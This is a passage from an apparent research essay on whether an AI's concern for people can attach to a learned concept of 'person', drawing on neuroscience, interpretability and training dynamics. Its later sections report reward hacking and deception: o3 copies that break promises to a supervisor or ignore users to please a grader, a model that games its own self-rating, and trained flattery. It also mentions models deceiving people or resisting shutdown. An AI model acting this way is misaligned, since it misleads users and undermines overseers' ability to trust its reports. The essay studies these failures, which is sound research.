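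Steven Byrnes, of the Astera Institute, gives a neuroscientific account with more parts. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which starts with almost no knowledge, and a Steering Subsystem, which contains genetically specified reactions. The Steering Subsystem has crude detectors for other people's faces, voices and ways of walking. When one fires, it switches on an internal signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species).

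That signal also trains a predictor in the Learning Subsystem. In a simplified form, let $c_i$ be how active each learned concept is at a given moment, and $r$ be 1 if the innate signal is on and 0 if it is off. The predictor guesses $\hat r = \sum_i w_i c_i$, and after each guess it adjusts its weights:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,(r - \hat r)\,c_i$$

Suppose a friend, Zoe, often visits. Each time, the face detector fires while the concept of Zoe is active, so the weight on that concept grows. Eventually the thought of Zoe is enough for the predictor to switch on the innate signal, even when she is abroad.

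This attachment could easily fade. When Zoe is away, the face detector does not fire, so $r$ is 0, and every fond thought of her should reduce the weight a little. To prevent this, Byrnes proposes, the brain sets the learning rate $\alpha$ to zero when attention is on something imagined or remembered instead of something seen. The predictor still makes guesses at those times but learns nothing from them. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes uses the example of a spider to show why some such arrangement is necessary. A brain that got a negative reward only while it could see the spider would soon learn to close its eyes to avoid that reward.

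For compassion, the brain also has to estimate whether the other person feels good or bad and register whether that person is a friend or an enemy. Byrnes thinks it makes the estimate with predictors trained on one's own feelings. A friend's pleasure then produces reward, and an enemy's pleasure produces the opposite. Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, but calls the compassion circuit speculative.

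If something like this mechanism exists, care can miss people. Someone who pays attention to a stranger's deformity instead of the face may never react to the stranger as a person. Someone who sees the stranger as an enemy will have the opposite reaction to care. People also have a reason to avoid thinking about a friend's suffering, because doing so is unpleasant. Care can also go to things that don't need it. Byrnes mentions concern for teddy bears, as well as Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's language model LaMDA. In both cases, care depends on what triggers the signal for another person, which can be a thought as well as a sight. Lemoine's case isn't simply a cue failure, since a text conversation has no face.

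Cannell and Byrnes disagree about how independent a learned attachment becomes. In Cannell's theory, proxy matching, the learned circuit takes over and the crude one becomes unnecessary. Byrnes thinks that learning never stops, and that a desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward. The experiment at the University of Southern California fits Cannell's theory a little better, because the attachment continued after the rewards stopped, but it doesn't show that an attachment could last that way for decades. If Byrnes is right, a parent's love for an absent daughter still depends on the innate reactions that first trained it.

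### Values that come from words

People also care about others whose faces they will never see, including strangers they donate to and future generations. Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, thinks such values are mainly verbal concepts. According to *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), the brain learns these concepts much as a language model does, by predicting what other people say and do, and connects them only loosely to innate drives.

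In Millidge's explanation, innate rewards are rare when someone is safe and well fed, so they give little guidance about what to do next. The brain relies instead on its learned sense of what a person *should* do, which comes mostly from the surrounding culture. Words such as "good" and "right" already have positive feelings attached to them, and praise and blame connect other concepts to those feelings.

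Learned concepts can also correct innate reactions. Millidge's example is that people fear a real snake but not a photograph of one. A detector that responds to the shape would react to both, so the cortex must be able to override its response. Parents presumably override their reaction to a crying doll in a similar way, because they know it is a toy.

Care based on verbal concepts can also misfire, because feelings about one concept spread to others that the brain represents as similar. Repetition can make two concepts more similar, so people who constantly hear a political slogan alongside things they already like may come to like the slogan, whether or not there is any logical connection. Millidge thinks most propaganda works this way. Propaganda that links a group of people with vermin could reduce concern for them without changing innate cues such as how their faces look.

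Millidge calls the theory speculative, and it may overstate the role of words. One commenter noted that people easily value one meaning of an ambiguous word and not the other, and that some people have little inner speech. Another doubted that innate drives ever become weak enough for verbal values to guide behavior, since the drive for social status is active nearly all the time.

Millidge has also argued that empathy needs no special evolved mechanism, because a brain that has learned to value its own good feelings will naturally come to value other people's. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*, because brains can easily assign different feelings to similar things, as when a person loves feta and dislikes tofu. A brain could likewise learn that someone else's stubbed toe looks much like its own but doesn't hurt. If Byrnes is right, an accurate concept of other people's pain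 isn't enough to make anyone care about it, and humans needed an innate mechanism as well.

### One hungry girl or millions of hungry people

If learned concepts made care independent of cues, a photograph of one hungry child should add little to the knowledge that millions are hungry. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic tested something close to this in the first experiment of *Sympathy and callousness* (2006). They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five dollars each to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Half saw a picture and short description of a little girl, while the others read facts about hunger in Africa.

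Half of each group first read a brief lesson on how people respond more strongly to particular victims than to statistics. Its example was "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas and for whose rescue the public sent more than $700,000. The average donations were:

| | Girl with a picture | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson beforehand | $1.36 | $1.26 |

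Without the lesson, people gave more than twice as much to the girl as they gave in response to the statistics. The lesson, which led people to think about this inconsistency, removed nearly all of the difference, but only because they gave the girl less. Donations in response to the statistics hardly changed.

The picture may not have been responsible. The girl's version also had a story and a single victim, and people who saw it didn't report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the statistics (p = 0.18). Small and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people gave more to the housing charity Habitat for Humanity when they read in its letter that a family "has been selected" for a house than when they read that a family "will be selected". Neither letter identified the family. Readers had no face or name to respond to, so the extra generosity must have come from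 the *idea* of a particular family, which makes it an effect of a concept.

The effect itself is now in doubt. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated the research by Small and colleagues and found no support for the effect. It explained an estimated 0.0% of the variation in donations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0% to 0.3%, compared with 6% in the original experiment.

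A second replication also failed. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "identified victim" effect*, reported that a name and face increased donations to a single victim. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated one of these experiments online with 2,003 Americans and found no evidence that people would give more to an identified victim than to an unidentified one. Cues may still affect generosity, but the failed replications make the $2.83 and $1.17 figures poor evidence that they do.

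### Why the first premise is only half right

Glocker and colleagues' altered photographs of infants provide the better evidence that cues still matter. AIBO's owners are further evidence, since many became attached to the robot even though they presumably knew it was a machine.

Human care is therefore probably layered. Crude innate detectors help determine which people a brain learns to care about. Learned concepts of those people then allow the care to continue when they are absent or have changed, and language extends some of it to strangers. The innate detectors remain active, so a robot dog can still trigger care.

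The claim that human care misfires because it runs on crude innate cues is about half right. It fits the robot dog AIBO well, but not a gosling that follows one particular farmer, or a person whose sympathy has shrunk because of propaganda. In those two cases, the fault lies in what the animal or person learned, and a better detector for faces would not correct it.

Human care is evidence that a motive can become attached to a learned concept and stay attached for decades, which supports the case that an AI's concern could do the same. It is weaker evidence that a rich concept keeps care directed at the right things, because human adults have very rich concepts of a person and still misdirect their care. An AI with no innate response to large eyes and round cheeks might never make the mistake that AIBO's owners made. It could still attach its concern to the wrong thing, as the gosling did,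 if the rewards in its training happened to match some other concept better than "person".

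## What a language model learns about persons

The gosling connected a working instinct to the wrong concept. A language model can avoid that mistake only if training first gives it a concept of a person to which its concern can attach. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that language models represent what people believe, want and feel, and that changing these representations changes what the models write. It is less clear whether any model has a single representation of "person".

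### Why predicting text takes a model of people

In pretraining, a model incurs a penalty of $-\log p$ for each word, where $p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Psychologists test young children with a story in which Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Suppose a training text tells this story and continues, "Sally comes back and looks for her marble in the basket." A model that tracks only where the marble is might give "basket" a probability of 0.05, for a penalty of 3.0, while one that tracks what Sally saw might give it 0.95, for a penalty of 0.05. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty, so it favours machinery that tracks what Sally saw.

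Much ordinary writing depends on facts of this kind. What a widow writes to her brother-in-law depends on how he treated her husband, what she wants from him now and what she thinks he has already heard. The shape of her face seldom helps predict her next sentence. A model that learns only from text has never seen a face. Round cheeks and large eyes appear in its training data only as words, in passages that also mention whose child is being described and why she is crying.

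But training on prediction rewards a right answer regardless of how the model reaches it, and false-belief stories are so common in training text that a model could get many of them right from memory. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites an earlier test that selected especially difficult variants of these stories. GPT-4o answered 9% of them correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered none. Those models are old now, and adults sometimes fail altered versions too, but the result is a good reason to look at how a model reaches its answer.

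### Tracking what someone believes

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, its *activations*, for every word. Researchers can copy activations from a run on one story into a run on another and see whether the model's answer changes as their theory predicts.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, copied activations from one story into another in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes her container holds. The right answer is coffee. The researchers took activations from a second story, in which tea came first and was the right answer. When they copied these into the first story after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied them in between layers 34 and 52, it answered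 "beer", which was wrong for both stories but came first in the original one.

The answer "beer" makes sense if the middle layers hold a pointer, something like "the drink mentioned first", and the model looks up the drink itself only later. In the first story, that pointer leads to beer. Memorised answers alone would not explain this result.

The pointer holds little information about a person, though, because it identifies Bob and Carla by little more than their order of appearance. Sahin and colleagues tested whether such mechanisms are specific to people. They gave the smaller model Qwen2.5-14B stories about false beliefs, stories about outdated photographs, and snippets of Python code in which a copied list kept its old values after the original changed. Much the same *attention heads*, components that move information between words, handled all three. Across the model's heads, the pattern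 of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.90 with the pattern for code.

They also tried *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. A pattern taken from the photograph stories shifted the model's answers about beliefs by 23.2 logits (the raw scores that it converts into probabilities). A pattern taken from the belief stories shifted them slightly less, by 20.9. Human brains seem to work differently, because a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs.

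Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has machinery specific to beliefs. But if the same attention heads solve the equivalent task for a photograph, success on false-belief tasks is poor evidence for a concept of a person. Concern tied to those heads would also extend to outdated photographs.

### What the user is like and what the user wants

A *linear probe* is a very simple classifier that predicts some fact, such as the user's age, from a model's activations. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported that probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94–98% accuracy, and took this as evidence that the model builds a picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a check on that result, in which a classifier that used only short strings of words and letters, with no language model, did about as well. The probes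 may therefore have been responding to surface cues in the wording, much as a gull responds to an object's size without checking that it is an egg. The model may still have a picture of its user, but the probes' high accuracy can't establish that it does.

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) designed an experiment to rule out that explanation. Both messages in each pair share the same thing in the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," but an earlier sentence makes clear whether the sender wants it admired or criticised. Kwon trained the probe on seven ways of phrasing the wish and tested it on an eighth. The probe scored 100%, while a classifier that counted words scored 48%, no better than guessing.

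Probes also reached 99% on pretrained-only versions of two models, so training on prediction was enough to teach them the distinction. When the models had to infer the sender's unstated wish, for example from the birdhouse being a birthday present, probes still scored 87–95% across six models. Word counting scored 65% here, higher than when the wish was stated, so this result is weaker evidence.

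Three of the six models often failed to use what they represented. When the sender wanted admiration, Qwen2.5-3B gave it in only 65% of cases and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Steering the model along a direction closely related to the one the probe had found raised this to 98%. Steering at that strength could also override an explicit request for criticism.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied 13 broader attributes of users, such as gender and education. They asked three models multiple-choice questions about the user in each of some 58,000 conversations and prompts. They then learned to compress each model's activations into 128 numbers that would make a second copy of the model give the same answers without seeing the conversation. Editing those numbers in Llama-3.1-8B flipped 78% of its answers about the chosen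 attribute, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. In one example, lowering the user's apparent income made the model recommend cheaper travel.

The edits also flipped 37% of answers about attributes they weren't meant to change. Some of these flips may be reasonable, since a user's wealth is evidence about their education. The flips may also mean that the model doesn't represent a person's traits very separately.

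In a 2009 study, a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to human emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, and even experiments that intervene on activations, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Kwon's word counter and Holmov and colleagues' random changes are valuable because each quantifies what a more mundane explanation would predict.

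### Emotions, and whose they are

Researchers have found representations of emotions in these models in much the same way. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traces circuits of neurons and attention heads for six basic emotions, and adjusting those circuits controls the emotion in the text a model writes. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that the directions for emotions are consistent across layers, datasets and languages. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know which texts came from which condition all agreed that steering between joy and anger had shifted the tone as intended, though steering towards anger also reduced the text to garbled swearing.

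A concept of a person requires more than this, because the model has to keep track of *who* is angry. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) describes a direct test with models that process both pictures and text. The experimenters injected an emotion while the model processed a photograph of someone, then asked what that person felt, what the assistant felt and what someone not in the picture felt. The answers shifted most for the person in the photograph but also shifted for the other two, which suggests that the model connects emotions to individuals, though rather loosely.

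None of this shows that the model has feelings. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model may pick up the relations between fear, anger and shame from human writing without having any emotions of its own. That may not matter much for concern about people, where the model needs an accurate idea of their emotions.

### Whether one unit mixes unrelated concepts

Researchers found a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers came to think that networks routinely mix concepts like this because they represent more concepts than they have neurons, and started training separate networks to untangle them. If a language model had a neuron that responded to both people and something unrelated, and training tied the model's concern to that neuron, the model would care about the unrelated thing too. Its developers might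 not notice this while the model was talking to people.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to publish some of the original evidence for mixing, counted a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of these have one main job and about 7% have two related ones, while 2–4% remain unexplained. Many odd combinations can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak responses one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

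*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published, examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. It reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the Gospel writer John and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but it adds the word "John" in both cases.

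A neuron that doesn't mix unrelated concepts makes a network easier to interpret, but it can still fail to separate people from other things. The "John" neuron, for example, has a single function but responds to both an apostle and a piece of software. Such neurons are less encouraging for anyone who hopes the network's concern will attach to people.

A single neuron is also unlikely to hold the concept of a person. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), by colleagues of Cammarata, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model's specialised sub-networks at each step raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by another group, applied the same limit on error to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. For each piece of text,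 the smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons and the largest about 286,000. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

Tigges and colleagues also used their descriptions of neurons to write texts that made those neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion pieces of ordinary text. So even a neuron that people can describe well can respond more strongly to text written to activate it than to ordinary text.

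### The smiley-face dispute

An old objection to learned concepts is that no set of examples determines the boundary of a category. Hibbard and Yudkowsky's dispute over molecular smiley-faces was about this problem. Hibbard wanted to reward his machines for human happiness and punish them for unhappiness, and he described the result as "unconditional love for all humans". Yudkowsky used the smiley-face example in a 2006 draft chapter, which also compared Hibbard's proposal with the army's failed tank detector.

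In his email *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using networks like the army's. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that beat human accuracy and would "certainly not be fooled" by tiny smiley-faces. He also said that Yudkowsky was criticising an idea he had already replaced. In Hibbard's 2004 design, one set of processes would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, rewarded by agreement from the humans it currently recognised. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard added that Yudkowsky's AI could control a galaxy but could not tell a smiley-face from a human face.

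Yudkowsky answered in 2008 that telling the two apart is trivial, because a computer only has to check whether two image files are identical. The difficulty is deciding how to classify a new case. In his example, the training data contain three smiles, marked as positive, and a number of frowns, cats and vehicles, marked as negative. The AI later encounters things that were not in the training data.

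| Item | In the training data? | The sorting Hibbard wants | Another sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human smiles | Yes | Smile | Smile |
| Frowns, cats, a car, a boat | Yes | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| A new human smile | No | Smile | Smile |
| Molecular smiley-faces | No | Not a smile | Smile |
| Galaxies, nanofactories | No | Not a smile | Not a smile |

Both sortings fit the training data perfectly. The second also makes sense for some purposes, since someone sorting works of art would say that the *Mona Lisa* is smiling, even though she is made of paint. Hibbard finds the first sorting obvious because he knows what he wants the machine for, but the photographs don't show that purpose. Yudkowsky thought the 2004 design would fail in the same way, by mass-producing things that looked to the AI like programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

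The table doesn't show which sorting a network will learn, and neither does Yudkowsky's count of possible categories. Networks have since learned far better than his essay led readers to expect. Networks trained on chess games now play well, though Yudkowsky mocked the idea of showing a network winning and losing games and expecting it to play.

Years later, a critic asked a language model about the molecular smiley-face, and it gave the answer that Hibbard would have wanted. The model had an advantage over Hibbard's machine because writing often records what people want smiles for, and photographs of smiles don't. People also write down their judgments about cases that have never occurred. The model's answer is strong evidence that text can convey a boundary that photographs leave out. It is only weak evidence that the model could extend the concept to a case nobody has discussed, because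 its training data may have included the essay.

Others replied that the answer proves little about motives. Fine-tuning favours responses that people rate highly, so a model would give the approved answer whatever it would do with real smiles. Some countered that the model must have learned where people draw the line to know which answer they would approve of. Both points seem right, since the first is about the model's motives and the second is about its knowledge. Yudkowsky had described the real problem as *communicating* a boundary, and text has done that for this case. But judging a described case correctly is different from being moved by it. Kwon's models show this difference on a small scale, since some of them accurately represented that a sender wanted admiration and offered criticism anyway.

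### Where people themselves disagree

The smiley-face is an easy case because nearly everyone gives the same answer. Yudkowsky also discusses a hard one, Terri Schiavo, a woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. He argues that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could never teach an AI whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the question would not have affected how anyone sorted the pictures.

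A language model is trained on the arguments about Schiavo, but they don't settle the question, because the people who made them never agreed. The same is true of embryos on a larger scale. Some writers call an embryo a person from conception, and others call it a cluster of cells that may become one. To predict both kinds of text, a model has to learn who says which. It then represents the disagreement very well but has no boundary of its own between persons and non-persons, and more text of the same kind would only add detail about the disagreement.

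Uploads, people whose brains have been scanned and run on a computer, are harder still, because the writing about them is mostly fiction and philosophy. Suppose a model's concept of a person gives a living adult a score of 1 and an upload a score of 0.3. A million uploads count for nothing if the model's concern extends only to things that score above 0.5, but for as much as 300,000 living adults if its concern adds up the scores. If it had to choose between the uploads and a town of 10,000 people, the model would save the town under the first rule and the uploads under the second, even though its concept of a person is the same. Simulated people who never had a body might score lower, but a computer could run even more of them.

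Hibbard's 2004 design would let the humans whom the machine currently recognises decide who counts as human. The answer would depend on whom it recognised at the start. If it already recognised uploads, a million uploaded copies of one man could outvote the residents of a city on whether uploads are human.

A further difficulty is that an AI could change people gradually. Few would say that taking medicine for depression makes someone a different person, but many would say so of someone whose every wish an AI had rewritten to suit itself, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of an AI that keeps humanity but edits it. Many small changes separate these two cases, and the way people use the word "person" doesn't settle when the original person is gone. An AI could make each change without departing from anything it had learned about how people use the word.

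## How training connects a concept to what a model pursues

A model can predict exactly how people use the word "person" without caring about anyone the word applies to. Whether concern attaches to the concept depends on training. The hope that it will is based on something developers have that evolution lacked.

### What evolution could not aim at

Natural selection could not make people want genetic fitness, because nobody had that concept until recently. Carlsmith argues that AI developers have an advantage, because a language model has to understand concepts such as helpfulness and honesty before much of the training that shapes its motives. Carlsmith concludes that these concepts are therefore more likely, though not certain, to structure the model's motives.

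A concept that a model learns early may be more likely to become a motive. This is plausible because training changes weights in small steps, and connecting an existing concept to behaviour should take fewer steps than building a new detector. For example, if a model already represents what would help a user, rewarding helpful answers can strengthen the influence of that representation.

Carlsmith's evidence is mostly about how models behave. Fairly basic fine-tuning has produced models that behave well, even in situations somewhat unlike their training. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for goals that a person can recognise, such as finishing the task. Carlsmith complains that pessimists treat each strange failure as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the absence of more failures as evidence that it is easy. The complaint is fair,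 although good behaviour is weak evidence about motives when several motives would produce it. Carlsmith also thinks it quite plausible that we would find the motives of today's models rather alien if we understood them properly.

### The narrow target

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this argument in *If AIs are trained on human data*, another page of their online supplement. They accept that human data makes human concepts more salient to an AI, but think this doesn't help much. They compare it to a million monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typos corrected, than the complete works of Shakespeare, but still won't produce even the first act. In their view, a complex tangle of mechanisms drives an AI, and a concept such as kindness can become part of that tangle without determining what the AI pursues.

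The squirrels in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are a better comparison than the monkeys, because the monkeys type at random and training isn't random. Squirrels hoard nuts without knowing that winter is coming, since evolution could produce that instinct far more easily than the ability to plan. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced. Yudkowsky and Soares think training, like evolution, tends to reinforce whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour right away.

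Training often rewarded language models for flattering the user, for example, and the models seem to have acquired something like an impulse to do it. A model whose goal was to help people would praise them when praise was useful, but the impulse leads to praise even when it isn't. This does harm when the user is close to psychosis and badly needs someone to disagree.

But the squirrel had no better option, because its brain couldn't represent next winter. A language model may well represent that its praise is bad for the user and still give it. If so, a missing concept can't be the whole explanation of flattery. Part of the explanation must be that training rewarded flattery, which would remain true however good the model's concepts became.

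Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that caring about people "in the right way" is a small target, and their supplement illustrates this with several near misses, which are not meant as predictions. One AI grants every human wish until somebody wishes for humanity to be destroyed. Another satisfies people's spite as readily as their love. A third governs by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. A fourth counts all life forms nearly equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. None of these failures involves cues. The nematode AI is wrong about who counts as a person, while the wish-granting AI is right about that but wrong about what caring for people involves.

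A footnote to the same page describes a somewhat easier goal. If developers could motivate an AI to do what people mean, they would not have to load every human value into it. The AI would then need the right notions of "humanity" and of what humans are trying to do. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that current methods could instil even this. Still, a language model plausibly has both notions already, so the harder problem may be getting training to select them over the many similar notions it also has.

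### Imitating caring characters

A model that predicts novels has to write the lines of both a devoted nurse and a poisoner. Pretraining scores the model on the probability it gave to the actual next word. That score depends on how well a line fits the character, whether or not anyone should behave that way. In pretraining, the model therefore learns to write a caring character as one of a great many.

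Later training can make that character more common, but only if it turns up to begin with. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers show concern for the user, and that these answers earn an average reward of $\bar r_1$, compared with $\bar r_0$ for the rest. After a small amount of training on reward, the change in the share is proportional to the covariance between concern and reward:

$$\Delta p \;\propto\; p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_1-\bar r_0)$$

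If answers that show concern earn 0.2 more, the right-hand side is 0.05 when half of all answers show it, 0.002 when one in a hundred does, and zero when none do. The formula is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes simulated training runs whose results matched the equation very closely. Reward in these runs depended on the quality of an answer. The trait was not itself rewarded, but it was correlated with quality, and it spread unless no answer displayed it at the start. Concern for users, or a habit of sounding concerned, could spread in this way if kind answers also tend to be careful ones.

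The tendencies a model starts with therefore matter. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, uses a small model of training to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's early tendencies shape what reward later amplifies. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If a pretrained model already plays caring characters readily, later training has more caring behavior to reinforce, which supports Carlsmith. But the covariance would be just as large if the model showed concern only because concern tends to win approval.

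### Training on written principles

Developers can also write down how they want a model to behave, as Anthropic does in a document it calls a constitution, and use that document in training in more than one way. They can train the model on text that states or discusses the principles. The signal is again the next word, so it measures whether the model can predict what a principled AI would say. Developers can also have a grader score the model's answers against the principles. Because the signal is then the score, a principle affects the model only as the grader applies it, including any mistakes the grader makes.

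OpenAI researchers rewarded a model for showing good traits in realistic situations (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*). The model improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training had not covered, and the improvement persisted under adversarial prompts meant to undo it. In *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, The Decoder calls this approach fundamentally different from Anthropic's.

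Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. They trained it briefly, for 100 steps of 512 answers each, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. They got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their synthetic training data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

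This is some of the better evidence that training can reach a general concept, because habits that were each learned for one kind of situation should not carry over to new domains so well. It is less clear which general concept training reached, since a model that pursued the approval of whoever was scoring it would also do well on dozens of benchmarks.

In *Training for Alignment*, Gao and Wolitzky (2026) use an economic model to show why the effects of training depend so much on which motives an agent could acquire. A trainer prescribes what the agent does in some situations. The agent shifts its preferences partly to fit this behaviour, then acts on the new preferences everywhere else. If the trainer knows which preferences are possible, and full alignment is one of them, the trainer benefits when the agent's preferences are flexible. If the agent could acquire any pattern of preferences,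 the trainer gains nothing from this generalisation, because some pattern will fit only the trained situations. Real networks are not rational agents choosing their preferences, but the result suggests that human concepts might help by making a general motive easier to acquire than a collection of special cases.

### Learning from human ratings

People who compare answers for a reward model usually record only which of the two they prefer. The model learns scores $r$ that fit these choices:

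$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The reason for a choice does not affect training, a point *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) makes about selection in general. The result depends only on how often each action earns a reward in each situation, regardless of who judged the action or by what standard. In many coding exercises nobody judges the action, because an automated scorer checks only whether the task is complete.

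Reward models also get some of their leanings from the pretrained language models they are built on, rather than from raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and the others on Meta's Llama. Using 54 wordings of questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, they compared how the models scored words that psychologists associate with different values. Llama-based models tended to give higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The effect was of medium size (Cohen's $d$ of 0.40–0.43), and the underlying pretrained models differed in the same way.

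Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, using the same 77,000 comparisons and identical settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. In further runs, mitigating the gap took around 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that many did not close the gap between either model and a third, Qwen. Another team's reward models, trained with a method that may preserve more of the original model, still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

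This kind of inheritance gives Carlsmith some support, because what a model absorbs in pretraining affects what later training rewards. But it isn't evidence that the inherited values are good. Probably nobody at Google or Meta decided how "love" should rank against "success", and ranking the word "love" highly is very different from caring about anyone.

Ratings have a further problem, which is that training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit. Christian and colleagues give the standard formula for the model that reward training aims at:

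$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of giving answer $y$, and $\beta$ sets how far training may move the model from where it started. If raters choose a flattering answer over a frank one 60% of the time, the two answers' scores differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta=5$, training multiplies the odds of flattery by $1.5^5$, or about 7.6.

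| Flattering answers before training | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0% | 0% |

A model that starts out flattering half the time ends up flattering far more often than raters preferred flattery. The formula has no term for what the model knows about the user, so the result would be the same even if the model had an excellent concept of a person.

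### When approval becomes the target

Warm agreement is a cue for raters because it often accompanies a good answer and is much easier to notice than whether the advice will work out a year later. Training on ratings can therefore introduce cues into a system that has no innate ones, because the model learns to produce the cues that sway raters.

A small experiment shows how simple the cue can be. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small language model rate each of its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the rating as the reward. Training didn't directly reward the model for giving high ratings. The 60 runs produced very different behavior, including claims of bliss or party loyalty. In one run, the model learned to say that its answer was a complete draft worth "a full Band 10/10". This claim presumably led the same model to rate the answer highly, much as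 a swollen belly triggers courtship in a stickleback. Zhong calls the experiment mostly a toy project.

A model can learn to produce signs of approval without having a concept of approval. For example, an AI in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points, but had no concept of a reward to pursue. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly, such as by declining to cheat on a test because it expects the grader to notice.

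In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish such a model from one that pursues what its developers want. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, and trained each copy further on invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one version, the documents said that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, they said that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. Each copy then got a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

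| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late copy broke its promise at about the same high rate before it read any of the documents, so the 9% is more informative. The model became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Being told that the company's leaders wanted honesty had little effect when the grader rewarded something else, which suggests that written principles may have little effect if the grading doesn't support them.

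The late copy could distinguish between a grader, a developer and a supervisor, and its behaviour followed the grader. It resembles the gosling that follows a farmer, since something like a motive attached to the wrong learned concept. Such a model still relies on cues to work out what the grader rewards. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late copy for an odd number, but data accompanying the request showed that a grader was rewarding even ones, and the model ignored the user. Another model inserted an irrelevant pattern into its code because a grading file in its workspace checked for it.

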